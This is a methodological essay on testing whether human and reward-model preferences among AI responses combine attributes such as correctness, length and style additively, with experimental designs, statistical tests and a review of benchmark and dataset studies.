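Suppose the prompt asks why leaves change color in autumn, and a good answer needs six factual claims. A researcher writes one answer with six true claims, another with one of the six false, and a third with two false. These are levels 3, 2 and 1 of correctness. The researcher then writes each answer in 60, 120 and 240 words, which makes nine responses. The longer versions of each answer make the same six claims in the same order, but in more words. If they added facts, a preference for longer answers might be a preference for the extra facts.

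The false claims should be minor. If one error mattered more to the judges than any difference in length, they would always pick the more correct response, and we could learn nothing about trade-offs from their choices. Some errors are minor enough to avoid this problem. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2023) had GPT-4 answer 40 general questions in about 50 or 100 words, with and without deliberate errors, and edited the answers by hand where necessary. When crowd workers compared the answers in pairs, 100-word answers with several major errors did better overall than 50-word answers with none.

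People who do not judge the comparisons should verify the levels. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) found that annotators struggled to separate factual errors from the overall quality of a response, so the judges' ratings would be a poor check. A fact-checker with a list of the six claims can count the false ones without deciding how good the response is. A computer can count the words, and other readers can confirm that the nine responses do not differ in tone or fluency.

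The judges also have to notice the errors. *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) planted one to three factual errors in one of two similar responses. Annotators called 18% of the pairs ties and picked the intended response in 77% of the rest. If errors are easier to miss in 240 words than in 60, judges will seem to care less about correctness in long answers. A note listing the false claims in each response would solve this problem. Running the experiment with and without the note would show how much of any violation of independence comes from missed errors.

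Finally, the same judges should make all the comparisons, because people differ in how they weigh length. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) found that participants who more often asked for shorter responses in their other conversations gave length less weight in their ratings. Each judge should see each pair several times, with the order of the two responses reversed half the time. If judges must always pick one response, indifference will produce a split close to 50–50.

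Nine responses form 36 pairs. The responses differ only in length in 9 pairs, only in correctness in another 9, and in both in the remaining 18. Nine of those 18 pairs are trade-offs, in which one response is more correct and the other has the length the judge prefers.

### Does the preferred length reverse?

The pairs that differ only in length test independence. Independence requires that a judge who prefers 60 words to 240 when all the claims are true also prefers 60 words when one or two claims are false. Similarly, the pairs that differ only in correctness test whether the judge ranks the correctness levels in the same order at every length.

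Suppose one judge picks the short answer 90 times out of 100 when all the claims are true, and 60 times out of 100 when two are false. The judge still picks the short answer more often in both cases. If the judge has a fixed preference and sometimes makes mistakes, the smaller majority may only mean that the second comparison is harder. To show a violation of independence, the researcher needs one share clearly above 50% and the other clearly below it.

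The same counts mean something different if they come from 100 people who each judged both pairs once. At least 30 of them must have picked the short answer in the first pair and the long one in the second. Unless those people made mistakes, they violated independence, even though most people preferred the short answer in each pair. So the researcher has to record who made which choice.

Wu and Aji's experiment comes close to this test. They converted the choices into Elo ratings, the system used in chess, in which a lead of 32 points predicts a win about 55% of the time. The ratings for answers without language errors were:

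| Factual errors | Crowd workers, 100 words | Crowd workers, 50 words | Experts, 100 words | Experts, 50 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1091 | 970 | 1162 | 1029 |
| One minor | 1074 | 1002 | 1137 | 964 |
| Several minor | 1032 | 952 | 1024 | 873 |
| Several major | 1025 | 937 | 892 | 832 |

Both groups rated the longer answer higher in every row, as did GPT-4 and Claude when they acted as judges, so the preferred length never reversed. The only reversal was in the order of correctness. Crowd workers rated a short answer with one minor error above a short answer with none, but rated the long answers the other way around.

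That reversal is weak evidence. Only 80 judgments compared those two kinds of answer directly, too few to establish a preference of 55%. The ratings also pool 377 workers, each of whom judged at most 20 pairs. An Elo rating puts all the answers in a single order, so it would hide any intransitive preferences.

### A double cancellation test with 300 judgments

For double cancellation, we number the lengths so that 3 is the one the judge likes best and 1 the one the judge likes least. The pair (3, 1) is then a fully correct response of the least preferred length. Suppose the researcher collects 100 judgments on each of three trade-offs:

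| | Comparison | Judgments for the more correct response |
|---|---|---|
| First premise | (2, 1) against (1, 2) | 62 of 100 |
| Second premise | (3, 2) against (2, 3) | 60 of 100 |
| Conclusion | (3, 1) against (1, 3) | 41 of 100 |

Majorities favor the more correct response in both premises, so double cancellation requires at least half of the judgments in the conclusion to favor it too. Instead, 59 of the 100 judgments favor the other response. This looks like the pattern in the table of nine ranks that no part-worths could reproduce.

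The evidence is weaker than it looks, partly because the majorities could have arisen by chance. Suppose one judge made all the judgments and is indifferent between the two responses in the conclusion, which double cancellation allows if the premises are ties. A split at least as uneven as 59–41, in either direction, would still occur 9% of the time. If the judge is also indifferent in the second premise, a split at least as uneven as the 60–40 observed there would occur 6% of the time. The violation is real only if all three majorities are real, so the evidence for it is no stronger than the evidence for the least certain majority.

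The bigger problem arises if the judgments come from 100 people. If 62 of them support the first premise and 60 support the second, at least 22 must support both. Double cancellation requires only those who support both premises to support the conclusion, and 41 people supported it. All 100 could therefore have additive preferences. Assuming no one made a mistake, only support below 22 would prove that someone violated double cancellation. The same is true of one judge whose tastes change from day to day but are additive on any given day.

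If ten judges give ten answers each, answers from the same judge will be more alike than answers from different judges. The 100 answers then contain less information than 100 independent ones, so the percentages given above for chance results are too low.

### How many judgments the tests need

If a judge prefers one response with probability p, the number of independent judgments needed to distinguish this from 50% is approximately

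n = [(1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p))) / (p − 0.5)]²

The 1.96 corresponds to a test at the 5% level, which gives a false positive in 5% of experiments where no preference exists. The 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting a preference that exists.

| True preference | Judgments needed |
|---|---|
| 55% | About 780 |
| 60% | About 190 |
| 70% | About 47 |

These figures are for one comparison. A violation of double cancellation involves three comparisons, and if each has an 80% chance of being significant, all three will be significant 51% of the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting all three when the true preference is 60%, the researcher needs about 290 judgments per comparison.

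A person can't usefully compare the same two texts 290 times, because they would remember their earlier answers. The researcher could reword the responses or use new prompts, but each prompt has its own part-worths, so combining prompts has the same drawback as combining people.

Passing the test is not strong evidence of additivity either. With three levels of each attribute, there are 42 rankings without ties in which more correctness and a better length always help. Only 6 of them violate double cancellation, so a judge who picked one of the 42 at random would pass 86% of the time. Larger tables are more demanding because each choice of three levels from both attributes provides a test. Four levels of each attribute give 16 tests and five levels give 100, though the tests overlap.

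### Testing all the inequalities together

Order-constrained tests check all the inequalities jointly, because checking each one separately leaves it unclear how to combine the results. Each comparison has an unknown probability, the conditions rule out some combinations of these probabilities, and the test measures how well the remaining combinations fit the data. Heck and Davis-Stober (2018), in *Multinomial Models with Linear Inequality Constraints*, explain that the usual theory for comparing the fit of two models does not hold when the restrictions are inequalities, and describe Bayesian methods instead.

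One such method first treats all combinations of probabilities as equally likely, then compares the share that satisfies the conditions before and after taking the data into account. Heck and Davis-Stober distinguish two ways to state the conditions, and for the counts of 62, 60 and 41 the result depends on which one is used.

The first assumes a judge with fixed preferences who makes occasional mistakes but picks the preferred response more than half the time. Double cancellation then rules out combinations in which both premises are above 50% and the conclusion is below it, or the reverse. Before the data are considered, 75% of combinations satisfy this condition. Afterwards, the combinations that satisfy it have only about 7% of the probability. Dividing 75 by 7 gives odds of about 11 to 1 against the condition, compared with a model that has no restrictions.

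The second assumes that preferences vary between people or occasions but that nobody makes mistakes. The probability of the conclusion must then be at least the sum of the two premises' probabilities minus 1, which for these counts is 0.62 + 0.60 − 1 = 0.22. A similar rule covers the reverse case. Before the data, two-thirds of the possible combinations of the three probabilities satisfy both rules. After the data, the probability that both rules hold is about 99%, so the data favor additivity by about 1.5 to 1. Researchers therefore need to know where the variation comes from before they can treat the counts as evidence against additivity, which is the main reason to collect repeated judgments from each person.

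A full analysis would cover all 36 pairs and every inequality that additivity implies. *The exchangeable multinomial model as an approach to testing deterministic axioms* (Karabatsos, 2005) proposed a general Bayesian framework for such problems, and *On Bayesian Testing of Additive Conjoint Measurement Axioms Using Synthetic Likelihood* (Karabatsos, 2018) applied Bayesian testing to conjoint measurement.

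These methods also need a lot of data. *Applying Bayesian checks of cancellation axioms for interval scaling in limited samples* simulated answers to educational and psychological tests, where the two attributes are a person's ability and an item's difficulty. With 250 people, the method often missed violations that the researchers had built in, but with 1,000 it worked quite consistently. The researchers also had to simulate how many violations would occur by chance, because the violation rate alone did not show whether the scale was interval.

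### Adding a third attribute

To test mutual independence, the researcher could add coherence at two levels by leaving the sentences in a logical order or scrambling them. Scrambling changes neither the claims nor the word count. Adding coherence brings the total to 18 responses.

Suppose the judge dislikes long answers but prefers a fully correct 240-word answer to a 60-word answer with one false claim when the sentences in both are in order. Mutual independence requires the same choice when the sentences in both are scrambled. A judge who finds the long scrambled answer too tiring to read might choose the short one instead. Testing each attribute separately could miss this reversal.

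This test needs two clear majorities, one at each level of coherence, while the double cancellation test needs three. Mutual independence implies double cancellation if the third attribute has fine enough levels. Two levels of coherence are not fine enough, so the researcher should still run the double cancellation test.

A complete test requires 36 comparisons: the 9 trade-offs between correctness and length at both levels of coherence, the 3 between correctness and coherence at each of the three lengths, and the 3 between length and coherence at each of the three levels of correctness. With 190 judgments per comparison and one minute per judgment, a single judge would need 114 hours. A sensible researcher would begin with the trade-offs most likely to depend on the third attribute, such as the one in this example.

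### RM-Bench as a partial precedent

*RM-BENCH* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) introduces a benchmark for reward models that crosses correctness with style. It contains 1,327 prompts about general knowledge, mathematics, code and safety. Each prompt has a correct and an incorrect response (for safety, an appropriate and an inappropriate one), and each response comes in three styles: concise, detailed, and detailed with headings and other formatting. For general knowledge, GPT-4o inserted factual errors into correct responses, and people then checked that the originals were accurate and that the errors were present. Tests determined which code responses were correct, and known answers determined which mathematics responses were correct.

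Liu and colleagues measured how often nearly 40 reward models gave the correct response the higher reward. They reported three kinds of comparison, and random guessing would score 50% on each:

| Reward model | Correct response has the more elaborate style | Same style | Incorrect response has the more elaborate style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0% | 74.7% | 46.6% |
| URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B | 84.0% | 73.2% | 53.0% |
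| Nemotron-340B-Reward | 81.0% | 71.4% | 56.1% |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 57.5% | 67.6% | 69.4% |

The first model had the highest average score in 2024, but it did worse than guessing when the incorrect response had the more elaborate style. Its accuracy on these comparisons was 28.4% for mathematics. SOLAR, by contrast, did best when the incorrect response was more elaborate.

A reward model can score low in the last column without violating independence. Suppose a reward model is additive, with a correct answer adding 1 to the reward and the three styles adding 0, 2 and 4. The correct response then wins every comparison within a style but loses every comparison in which the incorrect response has the more elaborate style, so the model would be useless for many purposes.

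Independence has to be tested on each prompt separately. If a reward model prefers the correct response in one style, it must also prefer it in the other two, and averages cannot show whether this holds. Suppose a reward model chooses correctly in 75% of same-style comparisons. It may be wrong in all three styles on a quarter of the prompts, so that its preference never reverses between styles. Or it may be wrong in only one style on three-quarters of the prompts, all of which then violate independence. The six rewards for each prompt can be used to check which is the case, and whether the model prefers the same style for correct and incorrect responses.

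RM-Bench cannot test double cancellation because it has only two levels of correctness, and with two levels the condition already follows from independence and transitivity. To see this, suppose we use level 2 of correctness in place of the missing level 3. The first premise is still that (2, 1) ranks at least as high as (1, 2), where the first number now stands for correctness and the second for style. The second premise becomes that (2, 2) ranks at least as high as (2, 3), and the conclusion becomes that (2, 1) ranks at least as high as (1, 3). The second premise now compares two styles at the same level of correctness, so by independence (1, 2) also ranks at least as high as (1, 3). The conclusion then follows from the first premise by transitivity.

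If a ranking of the six responses has no ties and satisfies independence, some set of part-worths always reproduces it. Let d be the value of being correct, and let a and b be the two steps from the worst style to the best. The ranking shows only whether a, b and a + b are each larger or smaller than d. The only pattern that no numbers fit has a or b larger than d but a + b smaller than d, and transitivity already rules it out. Adding a third level of correctness, such as a response with one minor error, would make it possible to test double cancellation with RM-Bench.

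Responses in the same style can also differ in length. For the general knowledge prompts, detailed correct responses average 351 tokens (words or parts of words), while detailed incorrect ones average 406. A reward model that gives longer responses higher scores could therefore seem to reward errors.

### Rewriting responses with a language model

Writing thousands of responses by hand is slow, so researchers often ask a language model to vary one attribute at a time. Ghate, Liu and colleagues (2025) did this on a large scale in *EVALUESTEER*. For questions such as whether family is important, GPT-4o wrote two answers that reflected opposite values. It then rewrote them to be verbose or concise, hard or easy to read, confident or hesitant, and warm or cold. Human reviewers checked a core part of the data and judged 98.6% of that part valid on average.

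Ghate and colleagues tested six models that choose between two responses, including reward models and chatbots acting as judges. Without any information about the user, most preferred verbose answers and cold answers. In another test, the models were told a user's values and preferred style, then chose between an answer that fit the values and one that fit the style. They favored the style by about 33 percentage points on average. As with RM-Bench, this shows which attribute the models weigh more heavily, but not whether the attributes combine additively. Each style has only two levels, so the data cannot be used to test double cancellation.

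The researchers also kept only conversations in which GPT-4.1 always picked the intended response when it knew the relevant preference. That is reasonable for a benchmark about following a user's preferences. Selecting responses by a judge's choices would be a mistake in a test of additivity, because the discarded responses might be the ones that violate the conditions.

Rewriting can change more than the researcher intended. In an example from *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) added typos to movie reviews that began with a vowel. They asked GPT-4o to make one of these reviews start with a consonant and change nothing else, but it also corrected the typos, and the reward rose from −7.6 to −5.6. Someone who compared the original with the rewrite would conclude that starting with a vowel lowers the reward by 2 points. When GPT-4o rewrote the text again so that it began with a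 vowel, the reward stayed at −5.6.

Their solution is to compare the first rewrite with the second, since neither has typos. In their experiments, the resulting effect was close to zero, as it should be, however many typos they had added. But their proof that the method works in general assumes the reward is a sum of two terms, one for the unintended changes and one for everything else. A test of additivity should not rest on such an assumption. For example, if typos reduce the reward more in an incorrect response than in a correct one, differences in typos could create or hide an interaction between the attributes of interest.

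A researcher can avoid the assumption by putting all nine responses through the same rewriting process and checking that they match in everything except correctness and length. The check matters because rewriting may cause different unintended changes in different responses. If a language model also corrects a false claim while lengthening an answer, judges may seem to prefer long answers only when the short ones contain errors.

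*The Decision to Verify* (2026) took similar care in an experiment on whether people rely on a chatbot or check its answers. For each question, the researchers prepared a correct and an incorrect answer, each in a neutral and a warm style. They did not generate the warm answers independently, because they wanted style to be the only difference. The experiment had only two levels of each attribute.

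### People, reward models and AI judges

The same nine responses can test a person, a reward model or a chatbot acting as a judge, but the result applies only to the one tested. If a reward model passes, its ranking of these responses is consistent with additivity. As with the HelpSteer2 formula, this doesn't show whether the people who supplied its training data have additive preferences.

A reward model usually gives the same text the same reward every time, so only nine scores are needed to settle all 36 pairwise comparisons, and the ranking is automatically complete and transitive. The uncertainty comes from the wording. In one example from Liu and colleagues, a reward model gave 4.48 to a correct sentence about Schrödinger's cat and 4.47 to a version with one wrong word. A harmless paraphrase could easily change the reward by more than 0.01 and reverse the order. The researcher therefore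 needs many differently worded responses for each combination of levels, rather than many judgments of each pair.

A chatbot that compares two responses can change its answer when asked again, or when the order of the responses is swapped. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) found that all but one of the open-weight models it tested favored the first option to some degree. Otherwise the models were fairly consistent, with transitivity scores between 0.957 and 1, where 1 means no cycles. Averaging over both orders corrects for the position bias.

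The remaining variation still needs an interpretation. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) points out that variable choices do not by themselves show that a person or a language model is irrational, and uses models of random choice to decide how much variation a consistent preference allows. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) tests the Bradley–Terry model's assumption that inconsistent choices are just noise around one ranking. It finds structured inconsistencies in language models' choices that noise does not explain, and several rankings predict the choices better than one. Pooling the choices of a chatbot that switches between rankings therefore has the same drawback as pooling the choices of different people.

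The tests need so many judgments that it would be useful if chatbots could replace human judges. In *Multi-dimensional Bias in Modeling Multi-dimensional Preferences*, Hung, Midha and colleagues (2026) tested five language models on six published studies in which people chose between profiles, such as immigrants with different skills and countries of origin. Each model answered as the original participants, using their demographic details. All five closely matched how often people chose each attribute level, but none reliably predicted individual choices, and they often failed to reproduce which whole profiles people chose. A model can get the average appeal of each level right and still get the trade-offs wrong, and tests of double cancellation depend on the trade-offs. The study used relatively inexpensive models, such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, so stronger ones may do better.

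Wu and Aji found that GPT-4 and Claude agreed moderately when judging responses, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.51. Agreement between either model and either crowd workers or experts was only 0.09 to 0.14. The crowd workers and experts agreed with each other no better, at 0.08, so there is as much reason for caution about pooling human judgments as about replacing them with a model's.

No published study appears to have tested double cancellation on preferences between AI responses, with people or models as judges. The nearest studies test other conditions. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), for example, tests language models for transitivity and for an independence condition on gambles, which requires that mixing the same third lottery into two others not reverse the preference between them. A judge could satisfy this condition while violating independence between correctness and length.

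## Testing additivity in existing ratings and comparisons

Some datasets contain both attribute ratings and choices between responses. A researcher can use these datasets to test additivity without collecting new judgments, by fitting increasingly flexible formulas to the choices and checking how much each one improves the predictions. An improvement can have several explanations, only some of which count against additivity.

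### Three regression models

Take pairs of responses A and B to the same prompt, and let aᵢ and bᵢ be their levels on attribute i. The linear model puts a weighted sum into the Bradley–Terry formula:

ln [P(A over B) / P(B over A)] = Σ wᵢ(aᵢ − bᵢ)

The part-worth model gives every level its own number uᵢ:

ln [P(A over B) / P(B over A)] = Σ [uᵢ(aᵢ) − uᵢ(bᵢ)]

The interaction model also assigns a number uᵢⱼ to each combination of levels of two attributes. It adds Σ [uᵢⱼ(aᵢ, aⱼ) − uᵢⱼ(bᵢ, bⱼ)] to the part-worth formula, with one term for each pair of attributes.

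For the four HelpSteer2 attributes other than helpfulness, with five levels each, the models compare as follows:

| Model | Free numbers | What a clear gain over the model above it means |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 4 | |
| Part-worth | 16 | The levels are not equally spaced in log-odds |
| Interaction | 112 | The log-odds are not a sum over attributes |

Each model includes the one above it as a special case, so it always fits the data used to estimate it at least as well. The usual test compares twice the gain in log-likelihood with the gain expected from chance. At the 5% level, the gain is significant if this figure exceeds about 21 for the part-worth model, which has 12 more parameters than the linear one, and about 120 for the interaction model, which has another 96. A researcher can also compare how well the models predict choices that were not used to fit them.

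If the part-worth model beats the linear one, a weighted sum of ratings misrepresents people's preferences, but those preferences may still be additive. Researchers often skip even the check for linearity. *Learning What Evaluators Value* (Kitch and Shah, 2026) cites a survey of 83 biomedical papers that needed to check whether a linear model was appropriate, and only 15 did so directly. The paper also describes the Ramsey RESET test, which adds powers of the linear model's predictions to the regression and rejects the linear model if they improve the fit. But if people's overall scores were the square of a positive weighted sum, the test would reject the linear model even though the weighted sum ranks everything correctly.

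Kitch and Shah's own method assumes only that a higher score on one criterion never lowers the overall score. On hotel ratings from Tripadvisor, it reduced the part of the error that a better formula could remove by up to 69% compared with linear regression. An additive part-worth model might have done as well, so this result does not show that travelers' preferences are non-additive. In their simulations, the method also beat linear regression when the true score was a product of powers of the criteria, which is additive after taking logarithms. Kitch and Shah also prove that for some preferences of this kind, a fitted additive model can rank items about as badly as random guessing.

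*Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System* (Sprejer, Avalos and colleagues, 2025) illustrates all three steps. Ten language-model judges scored 2,000 answers on qualities such as truthfulness and clarity. Another language model, playing one of 14 characters such as a child or a professor, gave each answer an overall score. A linear model explained 54.4% of the variance in overall scores, an additive model with a free curve for each quality explained 57.5%, and a small neural network that could also represent interactions explained 57.8%. When the researchers averaged the scores of all 14 characters, the additive model explained slightly more of the variance (69.5%) than the neural network (69.0%).

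Interactions therefore added almost nothing. But 1,600 training examples may be too few for a neural network to find weak interactions among ten qualities, and no people took part. It is also unclear from the description whether the linear model gave each judge a separate weight, so the 3.1-point gain may not come from the curves alone.

### Interactions that a change of scale removes

Suppose that correctness and coherence each have two levels, and that fitting the interaction model gives these rewards:

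| | Low coherence | High coherence |
|---|---|---|
| Low correctness | 0 | 1 |
| High correctness | 1 | 4 |

Higher coherence adds 1 to the reward when correctness is low and 3 when correctness is high, so the interaction is 3 − 1 = 2. People choose the more coherent response 73% of the time when both responses are low in correctness and 95% of the time when both are high. Under the part-worth model, these shares would be equal, so with enough data the interaction will be statistically significant.

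The preferences are still additive. Taking the square roots of the original rewards gives 0, 1, 1 and 2. These new rewards keep the four profiles in the same order, and each is the sum of one part-worth, 0 or 1, per attribute.

Now compare the people who like long answers when they are correct and short ones when they are wrong:

| | Short | Long |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 1 | 0 |
| Correct | 2 | 3 |

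A long answer scores 1 higher than a short one when it is correct and 1 lower when it is wrong, so the interaction is again 2. No increasing transformation can remove this interaction, because the order of short and long reverses. To find out whether preferences violate independence, we therefore have to check whether the effect of changing one attribute ever switches sign as the others vary. We can't determine this from the size or significance of the interaction.

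Researchers often do this by drawing one line for each level of an attribute and looking for crossings. *Additive and multiplicative probabilistic models of infant looking times* gives the common rule that a monotone transformation can remove any interaction whose lines do not cross. Researchers need to check two graphs, one with each attribute on the horizontal axis, because lines can cross in one but not the other. In the last table, the lines for correct and wrong answers do not cross when length is on the horizontal axis, since correct answers have higher rewards at both lengths, but the lines for short and long answers cross when correctness is on the horizontal axis. With three or more levels of each attribute, even two graphs without crossings do not guarantee that a monotone transformation can remove the interaction. The table of nine ranks that violates double cancellation has no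 crossings in either graph, and no such transformation makes it additive.

The direction of the interactions also gives a clue to whether the attributes are additive on some scale. *The geometry of G × E*, a 2026 paper on genes and environments, proves that when effects are additive on some scale, an increasing curve that bends upward can produce interactions in only one direction. Squaring, as in the first example, gives such a curve and makes improvements reinforce each other. If correctness reinforces coherence but weakens the effect of brevity, no curve that bends only upward or only downward can explain both, though an S-shaped curve might.

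A more direct test is to fit a fourth model, in which the reward is an increasing curve g applied to the sum of part-worths:

r = g(u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ)

This allows any reward that ranks profiles additively, including the one in the first example, where g squares the sum. If the interaction model still predicts new choices better, the preferences are probably not additive, provided the ratings are accurate and the Bradley–Terry model describes the choices.

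The last proviso matters because the test also depends on how the model converts rewards into choice probabilities. *Modeling the link between the plausibility of statements and the truth effect* points out that nonlinear transformations can remove some interactions. Suppose people choose a more correct response 95% of the time and a more coherent one 95% of the time. If the two attributes don't interact, the logistic curve of the Bradley–Terry model predicts that people will choose a response that is better on both 99.7% of the time, while a normal curve predicts 99.95%. If the true figure is 99.7%, a researcher who assumes a normal curve will find an interaction, while one who assumes a logistic curve will not.

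A significant interaction does show that the Bradley–Terry rewards are not on the additive scale. In the first example, the two middle profiles are equally good, so the step in correctness is worth the same as the step in coherence. The gap from the middle to the top therefore equals the gap from the bottom to the middle on the additive scale, but in the Bradley–Terry rewards the upper gap is three times as large as the lower one. A developer who trained on those rewards could not justify the gaps between them by pointing out that people's preferences are additive.

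### HelpSteer2-Preference

*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) adds comparisons to the HelpSteer2 ratings and provides the most suitable open data for these regressions. Annotators first rated both responses to a prompt on the five attributes. They then judged one response slightly better, better or much better than the other, or said that neither was valid. They could not call two valid responses equally good. Three to five people judged most pairs, and the researchers took the three most similar answers, averaged them on a scale from −3 to 3, and rounded the result.

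These overall preferences correlate at 0.90 with the difference in helpfulness ratings. When one response was judged much better, its helpfulness score was usually 3 or 4 points higher. Annotators' ratings and comparisons therefore mostly agree, which is unsurprising when the same people give both within minutes. This agreement is little evidence for or against additivity, because helpfulness in HelpSteer2 is itself a rating of overall quality. An annotator whose preferences violate independence could still give overall ratings that agree perfectly with their comparisons. Calculating the correlation also requires treating the steps between "slightly better", "better" and "much better" as equal.

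Annotators showed a consistent preference in 45.5% of the pairs with equal helpfulness scores. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues conclude that comparisons can reveal finer distinctions than ratings from 0 to 4. That is plausible, but the procedure could produce such preferences by chance. Suppose annotators see no difference and choose at random between the two "slightly better" options. Three annotators will all agree 25% of the time, and otherwise their average rounds to zero. With more annotators, the procedure keeps the three most similar answers, so a consistent preference appears whenever at least three agree. This happens 62.5% of the time with four annotators and always with five. A better test would be whether differences in correctness, coherence, complexity or verbosity predict which response annotators prefer when helpfulness scores are equal.

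The researchers also trained one reward model on helpfulness alone and another on all five attributes. The helpfulness-only model scored higher on RewardBench overall (93.0 against 92.4) and on ordinary chat (97.2 against 95.0), but lower on difficult chat (84.2 against 85.5). Adding scores for the other four attributes to a rating of overall quality therefore brought no overall gain on this benchmark. This doesn't show that people ignore those attributes, since the helpfulness rating already reflects them. The comparison also doesn't test additivity, which would require comparing additive and non-additive formulas with the same attributes.

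A researcher running such a test should leave out helpfulness and use the other four attributes to explain the preferences. Keeping the pairs that Wang, Bukharin and colleagues removed before training would also improve the test. They dropped 10% of the pairs because annotators disagreed widely and another 22% because the overall preference was zero, leaving 7,118. The dropped pairs probably include many close trade-offs, which are the most informative about how people weigh one attribute against another.

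Preference strength is also useful for weighting comparisons, but not as a distance. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues tried a training method that pushes the better response's reward to exceed the other's by at least 1, 2 or 3, depending on the labeled strength. It scored 91.5, the same as a method that ignored strength. A method that gave stronger preferences more influence scored 92.7. The fixed margins in the first method assume equal steps between strength labels and a particular unit of reward, and either assumption could be wrong.

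Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, avoid both assumptions by estimating the boundaries between labels from the data. With the labels in order from −3 to 3, their model is

P(label is k or lower) = σ(ζₖ − [r(A) − r(B)])

where ζₖ is the boundary above label k and σ is the logistic function. If the boundary between "slightly better" and "better" turned out to be 1 and the next one 4, "better" would cover reward differences from 1 to 4. Trained on HelpSteer2 comparisons, the model predicted the exact label for 29.7% of 448 new pairs and came within one level for 72.5%. When the researchers instead added boundaries to reward models that were already trained, the best figures were 16.1% and 48.7%.

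A researcher could replace r in this formula with the linear, part-worth or interaction model. The labels would give more information per pair than choices alone, because they also record how much better one response seems to the annotator. The regression would therefore partly test whether felt strength of preference is additive, which is a stronger claim than that the ranking is additive.

### Toxic prompts and toxic responses

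The PRISM dataset contains conversations between about 1,400 people and 21 language models. Up to four models answered each person's opening message, and the person rated every answer from 1 to 100. In *Human Preferences for Constructive Interactions in Language Model Alignment*, Kyrychenko, Roozenbeek and colleagues (2025) used a Google text classifier to estimate the probability that each message or answer was toxic, well reasoned, compassionate and so on. They then regressed the logarithm of the rating on these probabilities, allowing for differences between people, conversations and models.

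Toxicity in an answer lowered its rating, with a coefficient of −0.659. The interaction between the answer's toxicity and the user message's toxicity was positive, at 0.244 (95% interval 0.078 to 0.419). If the coefficient for the answer's toxicity is about the same in the regression with the interaction, a toxic answer would get about 52% of the rating of a harmless answer when the message is harmless, and about 66% when the message is toxic. Toxicity would lower the rating in both cases, so there would be no reversal.

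Even a reversal would not have refuted additivity, because each message can have its own part-worths. The interaction may also reflect differences between people, since those who write toxic messages may mind toxic answers less.

In the same study, toxicity lowered the average logarithm of the rating but raised the odds that an answer would get the highest rating in its conversation. This may be because people disagree about toxic answers. If a toxic answer gets 100 from half of its readers and 1 from the other half, while three rival answers always get 60, the toxic answer has the lowest average logarithm but gets the highest rating half the time. Whether an attribute appears good or bad can therefore depend on whether the regression uses ratings or choices.

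### Attributes that nobody asked about

*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* uses the same dataset to compare what people call important with what they reward. Before their conversations, participants rated the importance of qualities such as factuality, safety and creativity. The researchers measured twelve features of 29,347 answers. Seven roughly measured qualities in the survey, and the other five, including length and formatting, were not covered by it.

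Length had the largest effect. An answer one standard deviation longer than the others in its conversation received 5.56 more points, after adjusting for the other features and for the model that wrote it. The corresponding differences were 3.69 points for relevance to the prompt and 0.05 for cautionary language, the measure for safety. The model and the position of the answer on the screen explained 19.5% of the variation in ratings within conversations. This rose to 22.6% with the seven survey features added, 23.1% with the other five added instead, and 25.6% with all twelve.

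A profile that contains only the qualities people say they care about can thus leave out much of what their ratings reward. But the survey features were crude. The measure of informativeness, for example, was the number of numerals and capitalized words per 100 words, which hardly predicted whether people found an answer factual and informative. People did find longer answers more factual. Length may therefore have a large weight because it stands in for information that the other features missed, rather than because people like length itself.

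The weight on length also varied between topics and between people. It was 1.68 points higher in conversations about controversial topics, which additivity within each prompt allows. Across people, it averaged 0.23 with a standard deviation of 0.17, both measured in standard deviations of a person's ratings. If these weights follow a normal distribution, about 9% of people prefer shorter answers. Testing each person separately would avoid mixing them with people who prefer longer answers, but participants had a median of only six conversations. Estimates of each person's length weight from two random halves of the conversations were almost unrelated.

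One comparison in the study is relevant to the form of the preferences. A linear model of ratings ordered 65.8% of new pairs correctly. A linear model fitted to choices, with the same inputs, did 0.35 percentage points better, and boosted decision trees, which can represent both curves and interactions, gained another 0.76 points. We cannot tell how much of the trees' gain, if any, came from interactions. Adding a part-worth model, which allows curves but not interactions, would have separated the two. The small gain also does not show that violations of additivity are rare, because a violation lowers an additive model's accuracy only when it causes the model to order a pair wrongly, and noisy ratings limit any model's accuracy.

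Other studies also leave additivity untested. Li, Ganti and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Human Preference Evaluation of LLM Rationales*, used boosted trees to find which of 12 attributes best predict people's choices. Correctness, plausibility and completeness ranked near the top, but the study did not compare the trees with an additive model. Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, conclude that interactions between features influence preferences. They added length, toxicity, refusals and similarity to the prompt to a reward model, which raised its score on a measure of ranking accuracy from 0.74 to 0.84. This was a larger gain than any one feature produced, but four features with purely additive effects could produce it too.

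### Judges that agree on attributes but not on winners

Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *JudgeProfile*, collected far more data by using language models as judges. For 50,013 pairs of responses, including 4,000 from HelpSteer2, 21 models judged which response was better and, in separate questions, which had more of each of 87 attributes, such as clarity or detail. The researchers used logistic regression to predict each judge's choices from its attribute judgments, with one weight per attribute. These regressions predicted about 82% of the choices.

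They also looked for cases where two judges had both judged at least 20 attributes consistently and agreed on all of them. The judges still chose different winners in 14.5% of these cases. This is compatible with additive preferences, because two additive judges with different weights can disagree about a trade-off. In a small study with seven people and 21 contested pairs, the raters agreed on 92.8% of attribute comparisons but only 57.6% of overall choices.

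Fitting the weights to the preferred responses recorded in each dataset raised the judges' average agreement with those records from 66.48% to 71.97% on new pairs. This supports weighted sums as a practical tool, but Cao and colleagues note that the linear fit does not imply that judges combine attributes linearly, and that interactions are possible. Retraining the judges on all the data beat reweighting by 1.4 to 3.5 points for three of the four judges they retrained, and they suggest that interactions may be one reason. But retraining can also change how a judge assesses the attributes.

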